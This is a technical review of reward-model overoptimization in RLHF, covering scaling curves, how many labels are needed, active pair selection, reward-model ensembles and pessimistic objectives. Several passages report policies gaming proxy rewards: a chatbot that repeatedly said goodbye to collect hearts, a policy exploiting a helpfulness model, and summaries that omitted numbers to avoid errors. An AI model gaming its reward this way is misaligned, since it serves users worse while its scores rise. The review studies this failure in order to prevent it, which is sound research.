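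Win rates rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Under weak penalties, the policies often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold reward. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fit about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which formula is right.

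Rafailov and colleagues also measured how often the scores implied by the trained policies ranked pairs correctly. Among models of the same size, this accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate. A developer who watches only the training loss or the accuracy on pairs could therefore miss the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that appear in no comparison. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also writes them equally often. A policy that writes A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time. The loss doesn't keep the policy from drifting toward C, even though no label favors it. In a small artificial environment,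 they found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the win rates at a given divergence, but they still rose and then fell as divergence increased.

### A gold model is not a person

The most obvious objection to Gao and colleagues' experiment is that its gold standard was itself a reward model. In one example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, which is the right answer. Among 100, it scored an answer about tornadoes highest, and the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. A person would recognize this as overoptimization. But among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge.

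Errors of this kind could bias the curves in either direction. The gold and proxy models had similar designs, so they may have shared weaknesses that people don't have. If so, the true reward would start to fall earlier than it did in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real labels. The gold model's labels were also always consistent with each other, unlike those of human raters.

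Experiments with people have confirmed this general pattern. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that labelers liked summaries less once the policy had moved too far from its reference. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), crowdworkers labeled the training comparisons and also judged the resulting policies, which were built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Win rates rose and then fell as the researchers used more PPO steps or a larger n in best-of-n sampling.

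The fall disappeared when GPT-4 with a single prompt replaced the crowdworkers in both roles, although GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did. The fall returned when a varied set of simulated raters, whose labels included random errors, took over. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so contribute to overoptimization. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because the gold reward also fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels had no such noise.

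Tests like these remain rare. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o in place of people because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to give a numerical score throughout training. A test with known answers can also reveal the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek's researchers trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the policy learned to exploit it and got worse at complex reasoning.

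In the largest recent test, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

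| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The most heavily optimized chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Hearts from real people still kept rising, so the policy had not overoptimized by that measure. But helpfulness and safety, as scored by other reward models, declined. Han and colleagues tested only three weights and did not ask people to rate helpfulness, so their results don't show the full curve.

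In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) do use human ratings as the gold standard, but only for very light optimization. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and gave more weight to the items a proxy scored highly. They used 30% of the items to predict how much this weighting would raise the average human rating of the rest. Their formula is the sum of a term proportional to the KL divergence and a term proportional to its square root, the same form as the best-of-n curve.

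On the summaries, the average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215 rating points. The square-root term alone predicted the gain with an average error of 0.031 points, and adding the other term reduced the error to 0.017. The curve's early bend can therefore be estimated from human ratings before any training. But Choi and colleagues tested the formula mainly up to 0.10 nats, and up to 0.20 nats on the summaries. These are small distances, since choosing the better of two outputs already moves a policy about 0.19 nats from its reference.

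## How many labels are needed, and which outputs to label

A reward model trained on more comparisons usually stays accurate farther from the reference policy, so collecting more labels is the most direct way to delay overoptimization. How much a label helps also depends on when a person gives it and which two outputs they compare.

### The first two thousand comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons as well as the size of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance, and optimizing a policy against them brought very little gold reward. Above 2,000, all the reward models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

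A small dataset also means fewer training steps, which might have explained the poor results. To check, the researchers trained on the same comparisons four times over. This didn't change the gold reward, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The poor results therefore came from a shortage of comparisons, which extra training on the same data could not fix.

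The threshold of 2,000 probably does not hold in general. Larger reward models did not cross it much sooner than small ones. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that their setup may be the cause. In 2017, only 700 comparisons were needed to train simulated robots. In a newer experiment by Aouad and colleagues, described below, one smooth curve fits the results from 600 comparisons upward.

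### More labels, slightly better predictions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to reward models trained on real human comparisons. With $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds about 1.0 percentage point of accuracy and doubling the parameters adds about 0.5. By this formula, a reward model with 100 billion parameters would need about 590,000 comparisons instead of 80,000 to go from 72% to 75%. Stiennon and colleagues had found gains of 1.1 points for doubling the comparisons and 1.8 for doubling the parameters. The formula fits the data only roughly. When Bai and colleagues trained on the Reddit summaries instead, accuracy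 changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and they found it hard to make simple predictions.

The formula also treats all comparisons as equally useful. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, could be enough training data for a general test of reward models. On that test, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

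Bad labels can cancel the benefit of more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the project's initial reward model. Curation helped, and some of the rejected pairs became useful once the developers swapped which response was marked as preferred. In *WorldPM* (2025), by contrast, Alibaba's Qwen team trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums, and test error kept falling as a power law, as it does in pretraining.

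A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately may not produce a much better policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on varying amounts of data and tested them with best-of-n. More data helped, and new prompts helped more than additional responses to old prompts. But policies trained by reinforcement learning gained much less than best-of-n did. They improved quickly at first, but then their benchmark scores rose little even as the learned reward kept rising.

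### A ceiling on what labels can buy

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues studied the largest gain in gold reward that any method can get from a given number of comparisons. They found that this maximum grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

Their mathematical model starts with a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random share $p$ of the pool is relevant, and the policy has to pick one of the relevant responses. The developer chooses $M$ pairs for comparison in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards or the prompt. The share $p$ therefore measures how far labels carry over between prompts. With $p = 1$, every response is a possible answer to every prompt, so each label is useful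 for all prompts.

The starting policy picks without regard to reward. If the trained policy stays within $K$ nats of it, its expected gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof sets one limit from the KL budget and another from the labels. For the first, suppose the policy could see every reward. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity under the trained policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the starting policy. Applying this to $t$ times the reward's distance from its mean, for any positive $t$, gives

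$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the second limit, suppose the policy could move any distance. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ are relevant on average. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best relevant response in the comparisons. A calculation like the first, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, shows that this response is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

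The table gives this second limit in standard deviations of the gold reward, assuming that the KL budget is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 3.26 | 2.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Increase | 21% | 37% | 58% |

When prompts overlap fully, a hundred times as many labels raise the ceiling by only about a fifth. The gain is larger when the overlap is small, because each prompt then benefits from fewer of the labels.

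For very large budgets, a method from Aouad and colleagues comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and have every pair compared, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of the relevant responses, as large as the KL budget allows, and picks the highest-ranked. 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 responses, and at $p = 1$ the best of them is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414, which raises the average to about 3.3. The ceiling also holds when the labels contain random Bradley–Terry errors.

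This suggests that developers should let the KL budget grow like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. At $p = 1$, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons would raise the budget from about 9.9 nats to 14.5. These figures show how fast the budget should grow, but they can't serve as settings for a real run, because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts and PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

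The ceiling also levels off with further optimization, whereas Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. The method that approaches the ceiling scores each response with the best estimate the labels allow, and optimizing further against that estimate does no harm on average. A trained reward model adds errors of its own, which can turn the plateau into a decline.

### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

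Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

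They then fitted several curves to these peaks. The table shows the share of the variation each curve accounts for. In the rows with noisy labels, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
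| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. The predicted form, $\sqrt{\log M}$, fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but $\log M$ fit nearly as well in several settings and slightly better in the noisy 0.6-billion one. The predicted form also held up when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same sampled responses, though they did not train any policies.

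The experiment has several limitations as a guide for developers. The gold standard is again a model. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The curve therefore measures the value of adding new prompts with their labels. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that adding labels to the same prompts might help less. The researchers also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer can't do. All the pairs came from the reference policy and were fixed in advance, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

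Adaptive collection could make a large difference even in their simple model. If $p = 1$ and the labels are exact, a knockout tournament, where each winner goes on to face another winner, can find the best of 10,001 responses with 10,000 comparisons. That response would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking them all by comparing every pair would take 50 million comparisons. The later pairs in a tournament depend on the earlier verdicts, so labelers can't judge all the pairs at once.

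### Fresh labels in rounds

A developer can also stop training partway, have people compare the new policy's outputs, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which a run that covers a distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) earns a gold reward of $d\,(a - b\ln d)$. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the total is

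$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k.$$

Fresh labels therefore add $b\,d\ln k$. In the earlier example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, a single run gains at most 1.8, which it reaches at about 20 nats. Splitting the same distance into two rounds would add 1.2, and going from two rounds to four would add another 1.2.

The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in every round and that the distances add up. To keep $a$ and $b$ the same, each new reward model must be as good as the first, which could take $k$ times as many labels, so the calculation doesn't show that splitting a fixed number of labels into rounds helps. The formula also can't hold for large $k$, since it would allow an unlimited gain, and Gao and colleagues expect their curve to fail at very short distances. More rounds also don't reduce the loss from noise, which is part of $a$.

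*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF directly. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. After the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy, and it fell below its starting value. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at large distances, although some overoptimization remained. For most methods, the improvements shrank after the third round.

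The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far, which by the fourth round meant four times as many labels as in the first. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first reward model, though it had no more labels. Fresh labels therefore help even when their number doesn't grow, and they helped most at the distances where the old reward model failed. The experiments of 2017 to 2020 had suggested this pattern but hadn't tested it.

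Starting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the last round's policy, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, the policy never recovered from the overoptimization of earlier rounds. This isn't quite a test of the formula, because Wolf and colleagues always trained for 6,000 steps, long enough to pass the peak, whereas the formula allows many short rounds that could each stop before it.

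### Choosing questions during training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares four schedules, the last of which also selects which outputs to compare.

| Schedule | Outputs compared | Updates to the reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random outputs from the starting policy | Once all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random outputs from the latest policy | Retrained from their starting points on all labels so far, after every 25,600 labels |
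| Online | Two random outputs from the current policy | Small updates after every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | The two outputs, from 16 by the current policy, whose comparison is hardest to predict | As for online |

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. It used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores of two outputs into the probability that one would be preferred, then sampled the label from that probability, so its labels contained errors, as people's do.

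The fourth schedule requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks, called heads, to the model's last layer. Each head starts from different random values and includes a part that training never changes, so their outputs keep differing where there is little data. Together, the additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 outputs, which can form 120 pairs. Each head predicts the probability that the first output in a pair would win, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 50%, it is zero. The average is 50% in both cases, but when every head predicts 50%, they agree that the outputs are about equally good, so a label would teach the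 reward model little.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Keeping online training from collapsing

Policies trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then rapidly got worse. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier policy avoided its effects, but both lost some of the improvement. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$, an "affirmative nudge", to the signal that trains the policy.

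In this method, the signal for an output is its predicted probability of beating the other output, minus one half. Each pair enters training in both orders. If the first output has a 70% chance of winning, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2, so training pushes toward the first output as strongly as it pushes away from the second. Adding an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05 would change the signals to +0.25 and −0.15, so on balance training would make the sampled outputs more likely.

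Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't prove why. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one text raises the probability of others, which may not be good. Direct preference optimization can drift in the same way.

### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

The uncertainty-guided method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured both win rates on 1,000 prompts that they had not used in training.

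They also project that a million labels collected this way would achieve the same win rate as a billion offline labels. They fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rate, where $n$ is the number of labels, and extrapolated both curves. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one comparison each, so the projection assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as it contained.

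The projection is very sensitive to the exponents. If the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels, it reaches a thousandfold at a million only if the uncertainty-guided curve's exponent $b$ is about 2.2 times the offline curve's. If the ratio were 1.7, the saving at a million labels would be about 150-fold. The curves also assume that the win rate approaches 100% under both methods. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels would match the uncertainty-guided method above that rate, and the saving could not be expressed as a ratio of label counts.

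The measured result has a different weakness, because the simulated rater also did the final scoring. A policy could raise its win rate by learning that rater's errors, and a method that learns the rater's preferences faster would also learn its errors faster. The tenfold figure is therefore good evidence that the method learns one rater's judgments efficiently, but it doesn't show that people would like the outputs equally well.

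It also doesn't measure how much choosing pairs by uncertainty helps, because it compares the complete method with offline training. Online training on random pairs also did much better than offline training.

### Why other 2026 studies favored random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs actively rather than at random. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of direct preference optimization, using reward models and GPT-5 models as raters. Win rates were about the same with both methods, but each cycle of choosing, labeling and updating took about 20 times as long with active selection.

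Active selection did help in one setting, when Gemma-2B, the weakest model, was trained to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the raters. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

These results are compatible with Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving, because Oh and colleagues collected labels online in both conditions, so the random pairs also got any benefit from fresh outputs. They also tested a different selection rule, which picked the prompts on which the policy's outputs varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy itself. They didn't use an ensemble to check whether that reward was reliable.

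In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested InfoMax, which selects the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain, much like Asghari and colleagues' rule. For each prompt, they had 30 open models write responses, chose one pair and had a language model judge it. They used the resulting datasets for DPO and for training reward models. The table shows improvements over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model.

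| How each pair was chosen | Four benchmarks, after DPO | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a 32-billion model against a 0.6-billion one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column of results and 0.02 in the second as noise. By that standard, the most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for DPO and about as good for reward models. Pairs with a large predicted gap were better for both. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat DPO on 60,000 random ones. Much of the improvement after DPO came from two of the four benchmarks, one on truthfulness and one on general preference. The last row shows the shortcut from Olmo 3, which needs no judge. It worked well for DPO but produced a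 poor reward model, probably because the same two models wrote every pair.

DPO uses each labeled pair both as evidence of what people prefer and as an example of what to write and what to avoid. An uncertain pair can be useful evidence but a poor example, since both outputs may be good or both bad. Asghari and colleagues separate these uses. Their rater judges the uncertain pair, and the verdict trains the reward model. The policy learns partly from that pair but mostly from pairs that match the highest-scoring of the 16 outputs with the lowest. These pairs have a large predicted gap and need no human labels, and some come from prompts the rater never sees.

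The benefit of choosing which pairs to label probably also depends on where the outputs come from. Thirty different models write responses of very different quality, so some pairs will have a large quality gap. When one policy writes all the candidates, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, the responses are more alike, and a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one.

### Uncertainty about the right thing

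Theoretical work also suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which outputs to label. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines methods that favor answers whose reward might be high. In one of its examples, the best of three answers is worth 1 point and the other two are worth 0. The method measures every answer against the best one, which has not been identified as the best. Its estimates for the two poor answers are uncertain, so the policy keeps generating them and people keep comparing them with each other, which never shows how either compares with the best answer.

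Li and Yan's result gives the policy at least a 16% chance of staying far from the optimum for about 11,000 comparisons if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty is 0.1. Always comparing new answers with the reference policy's can also fail, because a weak reference loses almost every time and the verdicts then carry little information. They propose comparing one answer each from the current and previous policies, so that the standard rises during training. They prove that this avoids the very long delays, but only for a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

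Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, reach a related conclusion for programs that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions. They show that the loss from having few labels depends only on the reward model's uncertainty in situations the best policy would visit. Since the best policy isn't known in advance, their method labels uncertain situations from which the current policy could reach states with high estimated value. In experiments, which did not involve language models, the method needed fewer labels than competing methods.

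Asghari and colleagues' method partly meets this condition, because it looks for uncertainty only among 16 candidates that the current policy generates.

### What a test with people would settle

The studies by Asghari, Oh, Melikidze, Wolf and their colleagues all used models as raters. People may find uncertain pairs harder than a simulated rater does. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement rates for two groups of summary pairs. If all the pairs in each group were equally hard, those rates would mean that a labeler picked the better summary about 81% of the time for pairs from a small supervised model, but only 72% of the time for pairs from the trained policy. A label on a pair from the trained policy would then carry about half as much information. A rule that seeks out difficult pairs could therefore lose part of its advantage with human raters, and the labels might also take longer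 to give.

A direct test would have four groups of raters label 20,000 comparisons each. One group would label offline pairs, and the other three would label online pairs, one each for pairs chosen at random, by uncertainty and by the largest predicted gap. Each group's labels would train a reward model of the same design, which would then be used to train a policy with the same algorithm. Other people, with more time and no part in the training, would judge the finished policies. Comparing the offline group with the random online group would show how much fresh outputs help, and comparing the three online groups would show how much it helps to select pairs rather than draw them at random.

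The test should also count the raters' hours, including time spent waiting. Updating after every 64 labels would take 313 updates for 20,000 comparisons. If each batch took ten minutes to label, policy training would pause for more than two days in total. At a dollar a label, the four groups would cost $80,000 before the final judging. If random online pairs did about as well as the chosen ones, developers could keep most of the saving without an ensemble.

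## Limiting the damage without new labels

A developer who has spent the label budget can still make better use of the existing labels. The developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons instead of one, and can give less weight during training to scores that few labels support. Both remedies take computing time instead of human time, and each leaves some errors in place.

### Several reward models instead of one

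Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points usually give ordinary outputs similar scores but can make different mistakes on unusual ones. An *ensemble* combines their scores. Developers can use the differences between the scores to choose which pairs to label or, when no more labels are available, to decide which outputs should get a lower reward.

Suppose three reward models score two outputs:

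| Output | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0, 3.0, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The mean selects B and the minimum selects A. The variance penalty also selects A at the weight of 0.5 used here, but would select B at a weight below about 0.155. Using the minimum avoids a bad output if two of the models overrate B, but rejects the better output if the third model is the one that is wrong.

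Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't set. If the third model added 5 to all its scores for this prompt, the minimum would be 2.0 for A and 3.0 for B, so B would win. The gap between the means would still be 0.4. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this with a small extra term in the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

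*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules in a copy of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled about 46,000 pairs, and each of five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on the full set. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of reward models raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum score or penalizing variance did not.

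Under PPO, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Coste and colleagues stopped it by adding a KL penalty of 0.01, which didn't notably lower the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its policy ended up clearly worse. Every member of an ensemble has to score every output, so five members take five times the computation of one, though four did about as well as five in most cases.

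### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test pairs, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers.

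Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection (on average), 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. Few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times for this gain.

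The choice of rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. One likely reason is that randomly flipped labels make the members disagree more, which a cautious rule can detect, whereas a habit that human raters share affects every member alike.

Some errors survived even with separate pretraining. Lists made up about 8% of both the chatbot answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of answers were lists. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain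 that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but can underestimate it far away, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Averaging the weights

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need fewer computing resources because their members share one large model. Each member adds only a scoring layer or a small set of parameters (known as LoRA). In a comparison the paper cites, the LoRA version was more effective against reward hacking.

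Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the parameters of several reward models, which leaves a single model to run. This works only if all the reward models start from the same pretrained model, since otherwise their parameters don't correspond. The researchers made the models differ by varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the fine-tuning checkpoint each one started from.

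Averaging parameters can also filter out some label noise. In a simplified two-layer model, if a share $p$ of the runs learn a feature, averaging their scores gives it a weight of $p$, while averaging their parameters gives it $p^2$. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight either way, but one that a fifth of the runs learn gets 0.2 from averaging scores and 0.04 from averaging parameters. Features that help only a single run memorize wrong labels therefore get less weight when parameters are averaged. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, the averaged model memorized fewer of them than an ensemble did, although its advantage on new kinds of summaries was under one percentage point.

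In 79.4% of comparisons, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model. The language model that judged the comparisons had also written the training labels, so the result doesn't show which policy people would have chosen. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in performance but did not raise its peak.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on length, the averaged model will too. A single averaged model also gives no measure of disagreement among the reward models. The method requires shared pretraining, which rules out the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

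### Trusting the score only where the labels reach

The minimum of an ensemble is a rough form of *pessimism*, which means scoring each output at the low end of what the labels allow. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out an exact version for a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output. For a single prompt, the pessimistic score is

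$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(y) = \hat\theta^{\top}\big(\phi(y)-v\big) - c\,\sqrt{\big(\phi(y)-v\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(y)-v\big)}.$$

Here $\phi(y)$ lists the output's features, $v$ lists those of a typical output, and $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much paired outputs differed in each feature, and $c$ shrinks as labels accumulate. If the paired outputs nearly always had similar lengths, the labels contain little information about length, and an unusually long output gets a large deduction.

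Ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, which minimizes the cross-entropy loss, makes no such deduction. Suppose output A is truly one point better than B, and C is one point worse than B. People compare A with B ten thousand times, but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the fit gives C the highest score the model permits, so a policy that picks the top score will choose C, which is two points worse than A. On average, the policy's choice is about 0.54 points worse than A, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce that gap. The pessimistic version picks A, because a single comparison leaves C's score very uncertain.

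Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with four possible outputs. In their example, maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 points on average however large the number of comparisons, $n$, is, while the pessimistic version's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Their guarantee requires *coverage*, meaning that the compared pairs carry enough information about the outputs the best policy would produce. The pairs needn't cover bad outputs, because the deduction keeps the policy away from them. Maximum likelihood is safe only if the data cover everything the policy might choose, including bad outputs.

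Developers can't use pessimism to find a good output that the labels don't cover. If C had really been the best of the three, the pessimistic policy would still have chosen A. The formula also assumes fixed features, so developers can't apply it directly to a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and interpret InstructGPT's KL penalty as one of them.

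### Pessimism in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate score from which to make a deduction. Its loss also holds the policy near the reference only on outputs in the dataset, and this hold weakens as the policy moves away. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply each pair's loss by

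$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the policy is now half as likely as the reference to produce each output in a pair, that pair counts a quarter as much. The reweighted pairs approximate a sample from the current policy without having to generate one. The weights can become very large for long texts, so the researchers cap them, which introduces some bias.

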